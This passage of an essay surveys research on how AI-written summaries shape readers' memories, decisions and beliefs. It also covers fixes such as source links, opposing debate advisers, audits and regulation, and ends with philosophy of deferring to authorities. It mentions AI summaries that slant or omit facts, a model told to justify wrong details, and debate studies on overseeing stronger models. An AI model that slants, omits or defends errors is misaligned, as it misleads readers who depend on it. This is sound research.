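ChatGPT wrote the summary, but the researchers told some people that an AI had written it and others that a human transcriber had. What they were told made no significant difference to their answers.

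These results are mostly about false statements. The memory test used a wrong sign, not a missing collision, so it can't show whether people forget an event because a summary leaves it out. That seems less likely for something as striking as a person being hit by a car, but an omission could still matter to someone who hadn't seen the video. Eiger told The National that she worries police departments may be using video summaries without rigorous testing. Police also increasingly use generative AI to write reports, and errors in those reports may affect legal proceedings, according to Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*.

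Another experiment found a much smaller effect. PsyPost reports that people who read a misleading AI summary had slightly more false memories than a control group, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. People who discussed the subject with a misleading chatbot had the most false memories, so conversations may be riskier than summaries.

### When AI text led to better answers

Summaries can also help readers. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people remembered and learned more from summaries than from full texts. A summary that omits a few facts may still leave a reader better informed than a source she would have struggled with or never opened. To test whether summaries improve decisions, researchers need a task with a right answer.

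In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026), 162 people who said they had medical training or clinical experience answered questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. They answered each question on their own, read an AI model's analysis of it, and could then change their answer. Over 939 judgments, their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%.

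Eight models wrote the analyses. The last three columns below are shares of all the questions that participants answered with that model's help:

| Model | Model's own accuracy | Changed wrong to right | Changed right to wrong | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.7% | 25.6% | 2.4% | 23.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.4% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 20.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 20.0% | 1.2% | 18.8 points |
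| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.1% | 22.2% | 3.7% | 18.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.8% | 14.7% | 2.7% | 12.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 10.7% | 2.7% | 8.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, retrained (first version) | 50.0% | 15.1% | 6.6% | 8.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, retrained (second version) | 50.6% | 10.1% | 3.2% | 7.0 points |

The paper's main figure for harm, 2.81%, is the average of the percentages for changes from right to wrong. Every model did more good than harm, and the more accurate models did the most good.

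One participant gave up a correct answer about a patient with earwax who said he could hear well, persuaded by the AI's warning that the wax might be causing "undiagnosed hearing loss". Cheng and colleagues interpret such cases as a bias triggered by the wording, here an excessive fear of missing something harmful. In the explanations they analysed, the most common pattern was simple deference to the AI as an authority.

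Some of the harmful changes followed analyses that reached the wrong answer, so wording can't have caused all of them. But in 19 cases people switched to a wrong answer after reading an analysis that had reached the right one. People might have made some of these switches anyway, which the experiment couldn't rule out because it had no group that reconsidered without reading an AI analysis.

Ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than following bad advice. Participants who were wrong when the model was right switched to the right answer only 36.4% of the time. A reader who distrusts every AI text would avoid the harmful changes but miss a much larger number of helpful ones.

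### Measuring what the wording costs

Cheng and colleagues propose a way to separate the harm that wording does from the value of the information. They compare three average payoffs:

- R₀ is what a person achieves without the AI's information.
- R is what she achieves after reading the information in the AI's words.
- R* is what a perfectly rational reader would achieve with the same information.

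The full value of the information is R* − R₀, and the loss from wording is R* − R.

Suppose a treatment works for 50 of 100 patients. Each success adds one point, each failure subtracts one, and leaving a patient untreated scores zero. Without further information, a doctor scores zero whether she treats everyone or no one, so R₀ = 0. She then reads in a digest that the treatment works for 40 of the 50 patients who have a certain gene and for only 10 of the other 50. A rational doctor would treat the 50 with the gene and score 40 − 10 = 30. But the digest describes the failures so vividly that she treats only 30 of those 50 patients. If the treatment works for 24 of the 30, she scores 24 − 6 = 18. The information was worth 30 points, but she gained 12 fewer because of the digest's wording.

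Nobody can observe a perfectly rational reader, so Cheng and colleagues had a language model play both the rational reader and a biased one. They told it to reason by Bayes' rule in the first role and to show common human biases in the second. They then had each model under test put the same facts into words, and measured how often the two simulated readers disagreed.

They disagreed on 1.1% of questions with GPT-5.1's wording, and the rational reader was only slightly more accurate. With the smallest models' wording, they disagreed on 9% to 16%, and the rational reader was 3 to 6 percentage points more accurate. Better models may therefore be less likely to mislead through wording alone. But these figures come from a program simulating a list of biases, and real people's biases may be weaker or different.

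The paper concludes that wording alone can lead people to make worse decisions, but its evidence doesn't quite establish this. The experiment with people used analyses that differed in their facts as well as their wording, and the experiment that kept the facts the same had no human participants.

The good results also come from a different kind of text. The participants saw the whole exam question along with the AI's analysis of it, whereas people who read a summary usually don't see the material it replaces. Leaving a symptom out of the analysis does little harm if the question mentions it, but a reader wouldn't know about a symptom left out of a summary. The participants were also recruited through a website and reported their own qualifications, so working doctors might benefit less, or might be harder to mislead.

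### Do small effects add up?

These experiments gave people one or a few texts and tested them soon afterward, but many people read AI summaries every day. Shu and colleagues suggest that routine reliance on AI could shape how people understand society. Small effects would matter much more if they accumulated.

Whether they do depends on how much of an effect lasts. Suppose each digest on a subject moves a reader's opinion by 0.1 points in the same direction, and that a fraction *k* of her total shift remains when she reads the next one. After *n* digests, her opinion has moved by

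0.1 × (1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*^(*n*−1))

which gets closer and closer to 0.1 / (1 − *k*). The long-term effect can be trivial or large:

| Share that remains until the next digest | Eventual shift |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 points |
| Half | 0.2 points |
| Nine-tenths | 1 point |

On the scale that Shu and colleagues used, one point separates moderate from somewhat liberal. None of these experiments measured how much of a shift in opinion remained even a day later.

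The formula probably exaggerates the danger in one respect, because it assumes the twentieth digest is as persuasive as the first. In the search experiment, summaries of benefits had less influence on people who already knew the topic. Readers also learn from friends, newspapers and their own experience, which may counteract the digests' influence.

The digests would also have to lean the same way. If each one were equally likely to move the reader in either direction, her opinion would typically end only about 0.23 points from where it started, even if nine-tenths of the shift remained each time. Accumulation is therefore most plausible when a person gets most of her digests on a subject from one model with a consistent lean, or from several models with the same lean.

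As with the hotel ratings, a consistent lean can also matter across many readers even if its effect on each reader doesn't grow. A summary that changed the vote of one reader in 200 would change 5,000 votes among a million readers, but an experiment with a few hundred participants would almost certainly miss the effect.

Agarwal and Sen came closest to testing repeated exposure when they hid Google's AI Overviews from some people for up to two weeks, but they didn't compare the two groups' beliefs afterward.

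## What helps readers see what a summary leaves out?

Companies that offer AI summaries can try to stop the model from distorting its sources in the first place. Alessa and colleagues tested 18 countermeasures on three small models. Three dealt with false statements about news events, and the other 15 with summaries that favour the beginning of a source or change its tone. Some only added an instruction, such as to be an unbiased summarizer. Others split the source into parts, reordered it, or changed how the model picked its words. The July 2025 draft gives these results, among others, for Llama 3 8B and Amazon reviews:

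| Method | Average similarity to the source | Favoured the beginning | Changed the tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.843 | 7.0% | 14.5% |
| Fixed space for each third of the review | 0.910 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Instruction to be unbiased | 0.889 | 22.9% | 15.2% |
| Sentences in random order | 0.891 | 11.5% | 21.2% |
| Negative words made less likely | 0.858 | 18.4% | 13.6% |

In the fixed-space method, the model summarized the beginning, middle and end of each review separately, and the researchers combined the results. The summaries became closer in meaning to all three parts, but the share that favoured the beginning more than doubled. Both can happen because a summary can move closer to every part and still move closest to the beginning.

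All 15 countermeasures made this score worse on these customer reviews, which casts some doubt on what the score measures. When the sentences were in random order, the model couldn't tell which had come first, but 11.5% of the summaries still favoured the beginning. If the researchers compared these summaries with the original order, part of the score must reflect what customers put at the start, such as an overall verdict.

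With the best method for preserving tone, 13.6% of summaries changed the review's tone, down from 14.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The method multiplied the probability of negative words by 0.3. That may keep a positive review from getting a negative summary, but it could also soften a complaint that readers needed to see.

Results also differed between models. The instruction to be unbiased lowered Phi-3 Mini's rate of tone changes on reviews from 34.5% to 25.5% but raised Llama 3.2's from 14.9% to 24.0%. UC San Diego reports that none of the 18 methods worked in every case and that some made models less reliable in other ways. A company would therefore have to test a countermeasure on its own model and kind of source. Some methods also need more computation, because the model has to write a draft, criticize it and rewrite it.

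Instructions may work better when they name the facts to keep. Asgari and colleagues greatly reduced omissions in clinical notes with rules such as recording whether the patient has drug allergies, whereas a general request to avoid inaccuracies backfired with summaries of science. The two results aren't directly comparable because the models and tasks differed, but "include side effects" specifies what a summary should contain in a way that "be unbiased" doesn't.

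### Evidence beside the claim

A company can also put the evidence next to each claim, so readers don't have to search a long document for it. The simplest form is a word-for-word quotation. A program can check that the quotation appears in the source, although somebody still has to judge whether it supports the claim.

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested this by having models answer clinical questions from medical guidelines and support every claim with a quotation. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 24.9%, largely because it misquoted. Claude Opus 5 quoted accurately but often included too little context to support the whole claim. Even an exact and sufficient quotation can mislead by omission. For example, a sentence about the migraine drug's average benefit doesn't show that half of the participants had no benefit.

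Some designs link each phrase in a summary to the matching passage in the source, shown alongside. In *Traceable Text* (2024), 21 people answered questions about doctors' notes with the help of AI summaries, some of which contained errors made by GPT-4. When the summary contained errors, they answered 70% of questions correctly with the links and 12.5% with only the summary and the source. They were also faster with the links, taking 1.8 minutes per question instead of 2.9. They felt no more confident with the links, so they apparently didn't notice how much worse they did without them.

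The study was small, and its questions were deliberately tricky. Participants had to spot a disagreement between summary and source and then select every correct option from a list of five. With summaries that experts had checked, the gap was 90% to 75%, which could be due to chance. Experts also took 10 to 25 minutes to validate each summary and its links, although a typical source had only 300 words.

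### When an AI explanation hides the errors

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to help people check an AI's claims. The 162 participants checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as the location of a study or its main finding. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the detail, and the third read a second AI's explanation of whether the detail was right.

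| Help available | Time per detail | Judged correctly | Wrong details caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83.1% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | about 40% |

The last column follows from two averages in the paper. If 30% of the details are wrong, the share of wrong details that people accept is

(0.3 − accuracy + acceptance) / 0.6

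where acceptance is the share of all details they called correct. People with the AI explanation accepted 86.5% of all details, which gives (0.3 − 0.808 + 0.865) / 0.6, or about 60%. They therefore caught only 40% of the errors, while feeling as sure of their judgments as the other groups did.

The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be chance, so a study that reported only overall accuracy would have missed the problem. It could even have reached the opposite conclusion if errors had been rarer. People with the AI explanation accepted nearly everything, so if only 5% of the details had been wrong and everyone had behaved the same way, this group would have judged about 95% correctly, compared with 90% for those with the whole article.

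The experiment probably makes AI explanations look more dangerous than they generally are. The researchers told the model to justify each detail, right or wrong, although it sometimes objected anyway. But participants believed it was checking the details. A model told to look for faults might help more.

The short paragraphs did well because they let people make up their own minds. But the search program found these paragraphs using the words of the extracted detail, which works well for finding a passage that contradicts a claim but poorly for finding one about a side effect the summary never mentions. For details that were themselves lists or summaries, people with the whole article were the most accurate, though their lead over those with paragraphs may have been chance.

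### Do readers use the evidence they are given?

Other displays have had mixed results. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers to arithmetic and reading problems. Highlights linking facts in the answer to facts in the question cut checking time by nearly 25%. They helped students recognize right answers but also made them more likely to accept wrong ones. A highlighted fact can be accurate even if the reasoning built on it is wrong.

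Law, Li and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*. Their design lets people hover over a figure to see how the chatbot calculated it. In their example, a chatbot states that 31.3% of a shop's mobile visitors from South Africa leave between filling a cart and starting to pay. Hovering over that figure shows that 67.3% of all these visitors put something in the cart and 36% went on to checkout. The chatbot's statement was correct, but it didn't make clear that the 31.3% was a share of all these visitors. Among those who had filled a cart, 47% left, which a shop owner would probably find more alarming.

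In two experiments with 90 people each, participants who saw these displays rated correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than those who saw no explanation. Showing the program's code didn't lower ratings of incorrect claims as much. The experiments didn't measure what people did with the claims. The two lead authors work for the company that developed the display.

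*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a large experiment by Kim and colleagues, tested ordinary links to web pages. According to Law and colleagues, the links led people to rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones, especially if the display also highlighted inconsistencies. This is a better result than the earlier finding that even random citations raise trust. The difference may depend on how many people look at the sources, and Kim and colleagues mention a study in which people rarely clicked on them.

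A display helps only the people who use it. Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which participants hadn't opened the supporting material, so their results cover only people who looked at it. If a display raised the share of errors caught from 10% to 80% among its users, but only one reader in 20 used it, the share across all readers would rise to 13.5%. Hovering over a phrase takes less effort than opening a page, so readers may use hover displays more than links, but only records of ordinary use could show whether they do.

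### A list of what is missing

Most of these designs start from a claim in the summary, so they can't reveal a fact the summary omits, but there are partial exceptions. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes a display that shows excerpts for each claim and whether they support or oppose it, which could bring up contrary evidence that the answer skipped. Participants' revisions of claims suggested that they had learned more from it than from a simpler display. In *Traceable Text*, two participants noticed passages in the doctor's note that the summary hadn't addressed. A side-by-side display could make such gaps obvious by shading every part of the source that no phrase in the summary links to.

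*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype for finding what a summary leaves out of a deposition, which is a witness's testimony under oath before a trial. The transcripts they used averaged about 3,760 lines. A language model lists the facts in the transcript, with page and line numbers, and marks each one as fully present, partly present or missing in the summary. A lawyer can go through the missing facts, click to see the testimony, and decide what to add. If she has two summaries, the display shows which facts appear in only one and which appear in neither.

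The paper is a demonstration and reports no test with lawyers. A model writes the list, so the list may also have gaps. In tests by Fox and colleagues, lists of this kind failed to expose most omissions. A lawyer might trust the list more than she should because it looks like a complete check.

A list of omitted facts can also be too long to help. If a transcript contains 400 facts and the summary includes 40, the list has 360 entries. To shorten it, the model has to judge which omissions matter, and that is the same kind of judgment that produced them. Farzi and colleagues suggest letting lawyers themselves mark which facts are vital.

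Patients could do something similar before they read a digest. The woman with migraine could ask for a fixed set of headings, such as benefit, who benefits, side effects, size and funding. If the model had nothing to put under "side effects", she would at least see the gap and know to look. The headings would add only a few lines, but they would help only with the kinds of fact she knew to ask about.

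### Warnings and marks of doubt

A warning label is simpler than any of these displays, but the evidence that labels work is poor. In the memory experiment with the road sign, labelling a summary as AI-written made no significant difference. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reprints the abstract of a 2026 study in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an AI assistant that suggested slanted wording. Their attitudes moved toward the assistant's position, and most of them didn't notice the slant or its influence. Neither warning them beforehand nor telling them afterwards reduced the shift.

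Those people were writing rather than reading, and the same study found that similar suggestions had less influence when people saw them as ordinary text, so warnings might work better with summaries. But a warning that a text may be biased doesn't tell readers which way it leans or by how much, and someone who overcorrects could end up further from the truth.

A more specific notice may work better. In Enke's experiment, a one-line hint about the hidden numbers reduced neglect. The digest about the cold supplement could include a line like "This summary describes 4 of the 10 studies found. Five of the ten support the claim." A reader who would otherwise have reached 80% could then return to 50%. Researchers still need to test whether readers of real digests would use such a line and whether a model could fill in the numbers reliably.

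Marks of uncertainty apply only to claims in the text, so they don't show readers what a summary leaves out. A model could be right to be confident about the number of migraine days and still leave out the fainting. Irons and colleagues do cite a study in which phrases expressing doubt made people trust an AI less and judge more accurately, but such phrases are useful only if they appear where the model is likely to be wrong. When Alessa and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to state its confidence in verdicts on news stories, it chose "high" at least 98% of the time. For stories from after its training, it judged both the true version and a falsified one correctly in only 19% of cases, compared with 25% expected from random guessing.

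### A second adviser on the other side

An opponent has a reason to supply the evidence a summary leaves out, whereas a warning leaves readers to imagine it. Michael and colleagues tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), using questions about long stories. A judge who couldn't read the story had to choose between two answers. In one arrangement, a single adviser who had read it argued for one answer, which was wrong half of the time. In the other, two advisers argued for opposite answers. Advisers could show the judge short quotations from the story. The judges and advisers were all human.

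Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time with two opposing advisers and 74% with one, and the exchanges with two advisers were about a third shorter. A single adviser could mislead the judge much as a misleading summary can, because the quotations were genuine but the judge saw only those the adviser had picked. An opposing adviser made it harder to hide a crucial passage. This fits Milgrom and Roberts's theoretical result about competing interests.

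Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human advisers with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Software marked which quotations appeared in the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

Later results mostly favour debate between opposed advisers. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, used language models as judges on a wider range of tasks. The judges always did better with two opposed advisers than with a single adviser assigned a side at random. But they reliably did better with debate than alone only when the advisers could read a text that the judges couldn't. On other tasks, the results were mixed. Readers of summaries are usually in the same position as the judges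 who couldn't read the text, since they haven't seen the source.

Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested disputed facts instead of stories in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. People judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change after talking to one AI adviser or to two that argued opposite sides. They were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with two. Those who began with sceptical views gained less than those with mainstream views. The format also matters, since debates with only one round of arguments didn't help people answer hard reading questions in an earlier study (Parrish and colleagues, 2022).

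These results may not carry over to everyday summaries, because an adviser who is wrong half of the time is unusually bad. If a summary led readers to the right conclusion 95% of the time, those who believed it would do better than the judges who heard both sides in the experiment by Michael and colleagues. A debate could make readers worse off by giving a weak case as much space as a strong one, as the fair-minded journalist does in Weatherall and colleagues' model.

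Debates also take longer to read than a digest, so readers lose some of the time a digest is meant to save. A shorter version would have one AI present the case for and against a claim. Irons and colleagues report that this has shown promise in fact-checking and may reduce, but doesn't eliminate, people's tendency to accept false claims. For a digest, a second model could be used only to find the passage in the source that most undermines the conclusion. For the migraine trial, that would probably be the sentence about fainting or the one about people without aura. Readers would have only one extra quotation to read, but the experiments on debate haven't tested this approach.

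### Independent tests and rules

Individual readers see too few summaries to measure how often a product leaves things out. Outside testers can measure this if they agree on what counts as a failure. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the European Broadcasting Union's study, lists kinds of failure with examples. It treats missing important details, missing important viewpoints, and false statements as separate failures. Other groups could use the same categories, but people who know the story still have to read every answer, and the original study needed 271 journalists.

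Automatic tests are much cheaper but can disagree badly. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) audited Reddit's AI search by running two automatic checkers on the same 2,000 claims:

| Verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Unsupported, according to a specialized checking program | 28.8% |
| Unsupported, according to a language model | 11.0% |
| Unsupported, according to both | 8.7% |
| Unsupported, according to at least one | 31.1% |

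If a regulator allowed 15% of claims to lack support, the product would pass with one checker and fail with the other. Comparisons between topics depended less on the choice of checker, since both found the most unsupported claims in answers about finance. Automatic audits may therefore be more useful for finding a product's weakest areas than for certifying an error rate. Both checkers examined only the claims in the answers, so neither figure includes omissions.

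Audits can examine which sources AI tools choose, too. beSpacific also reprints the abstract of a 2026 audit by Mowafak Allaham, who put 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. About 16% of the sources the four tools cited were AI-generated. A reader who follows a citation expecting an original source could find another AI text.

Companies could also disclose their selection rules. Anthropic already publishes the standing instructions for its Claude apps, and a 2019 EU regulation required search engines to publish the main factors behind their rankings. Such disclosure helps researchers more than readers. Instructions don't reveal how a model ranks facts, and many of Enke's participants were misled even though they knew the selection rule. An omission rate for each kind of document would be more informative than the instructions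 if an independent group measured it.

Regulators have so far focused on competition and publishers' interests. In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which covers AI Overviews and lets the authority set rules for Google. In January 2026 it proposed letting publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for its AI answers.

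A right to opt out would give publishers more control, but it could leave readers with worse summaries if careful news organizations used it and sellers didn't. Liability for false statements, which a Munich court has imposed on Google, could lead summaries to leave out more, because it gives companies a reason to limit what their models generate.

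## Is a person who judges from an AI digest still weighing the evidence?

Suppose a digest about the cold supplement describes three studies that support it and one that doesn't, and ends with the sentence "Overall, the supplement probably shortens colds." A reader can do at least three things with this text:

- She can weigh the studies, by asking how large and how relevant each one is and what the four suggest together.
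- She can weigh the digest, much as a juror weighs a witness's statement, by asking how often such systems are right and what they tend to leave out.
- She can adopt the verdict, by reading the last sentence and believing it.

In the earlier calculation, the reader who weighed the studies reached 80%, a worse answer than the 58% reached by the reader who weighed the digest itself. The digest showed a slanted selection of studies, so weighing them led the reader astray, even though it sounds more careful.

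People may not know which of these they are doing. Suppose this reader notices that three of the four studies are favourable, decides that this is good enough and buys a bottle. She would tell a friend that she had weighed the studies. But suppose she would have thought that four studies aren't many, and kept her money, if the digest had described the same studies but ended with "Overall, the evidence is too weak to recommend the supplement." Then the last sentence settled the matter, and she used the studies only to justify her choice. She can't discover this by examining her own thoughts, because she has seen only one version of the digest. In the shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues, people likewise misjudged whether the reviews or the summary had influenced them more.

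Someone with a page of links can see that there are several sources and has to compare them. *Position* (2026) argues that AI answers merge searching for, evaluating and combining sources into one step, which can leave users with an illusion of understanding and no means of checking it. In *Thinking Through Signs* (2026), two AI systems condensed three academic texts to a quarter of their length. The summaries were fluent and broadly accurate, but they didn't show which sentences were copied word for word, which arguments had been shortened or which examples had been left out. The demonstration was small and didn't test readers.

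*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the term "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation, and people feel they have an answer without having done the work of judging. This describes a reader who adopts the last sentence of a digest and thinks she weighed the studies, though it doesn't mean she was wrong to adopt it.

### Good reasons to believe without the evidence

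Nobody can weigh the evidence for everything they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of the carburettor. He could look into any one of these beliefs, but he couldn't look into all of them.

Hardwig explains how such beliefs can be rational by describing two people, A and B. A has evidence for a claim. B doesn't, but has good reasons to believe that A does, for instance because A has done the inquiry the question requires. Hardwig thinks B's belief is then rational even if B couldn't follow A's reasoning. Otherwise, the more a culture knew, the less rational its members would be. He concludes that being rational sometimes means refusing to think for oneself. For example, a patient whose doctors disagree shouldn't make his own diagnosis,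 even after reading up on his condition.

Hardwig denies that B's reasons are evidence for the claim itself, since the case for it gets no stronger when B finds out about A. This is debatable, because by Bayes' rule a report from someone who is usually right raises the probability of a claim for a person who hadn't heard it. Either way, Hardwig is right that the chain of reliance has to end with someone who has the evidence. For a digest of the migraine trial, it ends with the researchers who ran the trial, and the language model is an extra link. The reader therefore needs good reasons to believe both that the researchers did their work and that the model passed on what matters, which a high score for factual consistency doesn't show.

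Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objects that Hardwig makes trust in experts sound blind. A novice who can't judge two experts' arguments may still have grounds for thinking one of them better informed. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she could use, and someone reading a digest is badly off for most of them:

| Evidence about an expert | What a reader can usually learn about a digest |
|---|---|
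| Her arguments, and how well she answers a rival's | One text, with no rival |
| Agreement from other experts | Answers from other chatbots, which may have the same habits |
| Appraisals by people qualified to judge her | Audits, if anyone has tested this product on this kind of source |
| Her interests and biases | How the company makes money, but not which way the model leans |
| Her past record | Errors that came to light, but few omissions |

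Goldman warns that a smooth delivery is a weak sign of expertise, because skilled debaters can seem better informed than they are. In a language model it is no sign at all, because the model writes just as fluently about a trial from one paragraph of the report as from the whole report.

He also imagines someone who sits in a parked car with her eyes closed while a person nearby describes the passing traffic. She has some reason to believe the descriptions until she opens her eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A reader who opens a digest's links and finds only the manufacturer's press release makes a similar discovery. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether novices can reliably choose between experts even with Goldman's method, though it agrees that judging the issue directly is even less promising.

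### Should a digest replace the reader's own judgment?

Some philosophers hold that a person who has found a real authority should stop weighing the evidence. Zagzebski defends this view, called *preemption*, in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014). When an authority believes something, that gives a person a reason to believe it that replaces their other reasons rather than adding to them. Similarly, a driver who accepts the authority of the law stops at a red light without weighing the rule against being late. On Zagzebski's account, someone counts as an authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing her than by working the matter out myself.

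Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book, quotes the further condition that my reason for believing can't depend on the content of the authority's belief. If the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had reason to believe the opposite. The reader who would have followed whichever last sentence the digest gave about the supplement was treating the digest this way, though she had never decided to.

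The main argument for preemption comes from the political philosopher Joseph Raz, and it is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose an adviser gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, I get 70 right on my own, and our mistakes are unrelated:

| | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 63 |
| Only the adviser right | 27 |
| Only I right | 7 |
| Both wrong | 3 |

If I always adopt the adviser's answer, I score 90. If I instead weigh it against my own opinion and overrule the adviser in half of our 34 disagreements, but am no better than chance at picking which half, I score 80 on average, ten fewer. I get 63 right where we agree, 13.5 where we disagree and I follow the adviser, and 3.5 where I overrule it.

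Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, points out that I would do better to follow the adviser except when I know that the answer is wrong. If I can recognize three of the seven questions on which only I am right, I score 93. But to recognize them, I have to keep considering my own evidence. Lackey adds that even someone who always follows the adviser needn't set their other reasons aside. That person could weigh everything and find that the adviser's opinion outweighs the rest each time.

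Experiments don't settle how people should treat AI advice, because the answer depends on how good the advice is. In the medical experiment by Cheng and colleagues, most of the models were far more accurate than the participants, and participants lost more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. By contrast, *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who engaged with the reasoning.

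Lackey's main objection is that preemption leaves people defenceless when an authority is wrong. Suppose a woman regards her pastor as an authority on morality, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her other reasons, she has no grounds left for rejecting it. Zagzebski answers that outrageous advice can show that someone isn't an authority. If a doctor prescribed 4,000 pills an hour, the patient would trust her own belief about pills more than her belief in the doctor. Lackey replies that comparing the two beliefs is already weighing, and that people in closed communities may never find their leaders' claims outrageous. She also warns that someone who has relied on one authority for years will have ignored other evidence, and won't have it when she needs it if that trust breaks down.

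Lackey proposes treating experts as advisers whose opinions count as evidence, as jurors do when each side calls its own expert. Hexsel takes a middle position, defending a narrower form of preemption in which people may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. Hexsel argues that this view doesn't leave people vulnerable to experts who would exploit them.

Neither side of this exchange addresses what a digest leaves out. Under Lackey's adviser model, people can reject statements that conflict with what they already know. On either view, a reader would reject a digest that recommended 4,000 pills an hour. But a digest that leaves out the fainting conflicts with nothing she knows, so she can weigh it against all her other beliefs and still accept it.

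### Deferring to a machine

Scholars disagree about whether an AI system can be an authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* cites Hauswald for the view that an AI system can play the same role as a human authority because it has similar advantages in knowledge and is similarly opaque. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* notes that most definitions of testimony require an intention to communicate, which current systems probably lack.

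A reader can weigh a digest without settling this question. A thermometer also has no intentions, and people know how far to trust one because somebody has measured its error. The practical problem is that nobody has measured how often most digest products leave things out when summarizing most kinds of source.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the argument over preemption directly to AI. He thinks the usual objections become stronger, since AI systems don't hesitate or express self-doubt in the way that tells people to be careful with a human expert. Users may also assume that a system with a good record has already taken their own reasons into account. He concludes that an AI's output should be one reason among others. In practice, his rule is to defer to a reliable system unless one of these things is true:

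1. The question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system.
2. There are signs of bias or repeated errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
4. The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

This is closer to preemption than it sounds, because deference is still the default. The fourth exception would have to cover most omissions, but it requires the user to know the missing reason already. The woman with migraine knows that she doesn't have aura, but she doesn't know that this matters. Lange's rule works better for a doctor with test results in front of her than for someone who knows the trial only from the digest.

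Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, argues for preemption from the meaning of trust instead. Parents who hide cameras all over the house don't trust the babysitter. Similarly, someone who says "Trust me" can't then blame her listener for failing to check the other evidence, because she would be taking back her invitation to trust her. Google has put itself in a similar position. It places its AI Overviews at the top of the page, which looks like an invitation to trust them, but it has argued in court that it warns users about errors and that they can check.

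*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) distinguishes people who defer to AI because it is easiest, people who defer because reliable signals justify it, and people who defer because misleading signals persuaded them. The last group may have been quite careful. For example, a reader who counts a digest's citations before believing it has considered evidence about the digest, but since even random citations raise trust, she may have learned nothing from them.

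### Knowing that something is so and understanding why

A reader can also get the right answer without knowing enough to explain it. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, whose patient's test results arrived on her day off. A competent colleague looked at them and had time to tell her only that the diagnosis was pancreatic cancer. Matilda knows her patient has cancer, but Lackey argues that she is in no position to tell him so as his expert, because she couldn't answer any questions about it.

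The philosopher Alison Hills has a similar view of moral questions. Someone who believes eating meat is wrong because a reliable friend told her so may know it is wrong without understanding why. For Hills, understanding includes being able to explain the reasons in one's own words and draw the right conclusion in a similar case.

This ability is easy to test with digests. Suppose one digest tells the woman with migraine only that the new drug isn't suitable for her, and another adds that people without aura had no benefit. She makes the same correct decision after reading either. If her brother, who has aura, asks whether he should try the drug, only the second digest gives her anything useful to tell him. She would also need the second digest to see that she has reason to reconsider her own decision if a later trial finds that the drug works without aura at a higher dose.

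Readers don't always need the full source to understand a result. The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that scientists often understand things better through simplifications that aren't strictly true, such as treating a gas as if its molecules took up no space. A digest that left out the trial's length and dropout figures but kept the difference between people with and without aura could give most readers a better grasp of the result than the full report. But a digest needs to preserve the reason for its conclusion, and a high coverage score doesn't guarantee that, since the points it includes may not explain the conclusion.

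### Does an unopened source count as evidence?

Philosophers have a rule that the probability a person gives to a claim should rest on all the evidence available to her. Rudolf Carnap called it the *requirement of total evidence*. Carl Hempel showed that without it, two arguments can each start from true premises and make opposite conclusions highly probable. In the migraine trial, the average result suggests that the drug will help the woman, and the result for people without aura suggests that it won't. Both results are true, and without the requirement she could use the first and ignore the second.

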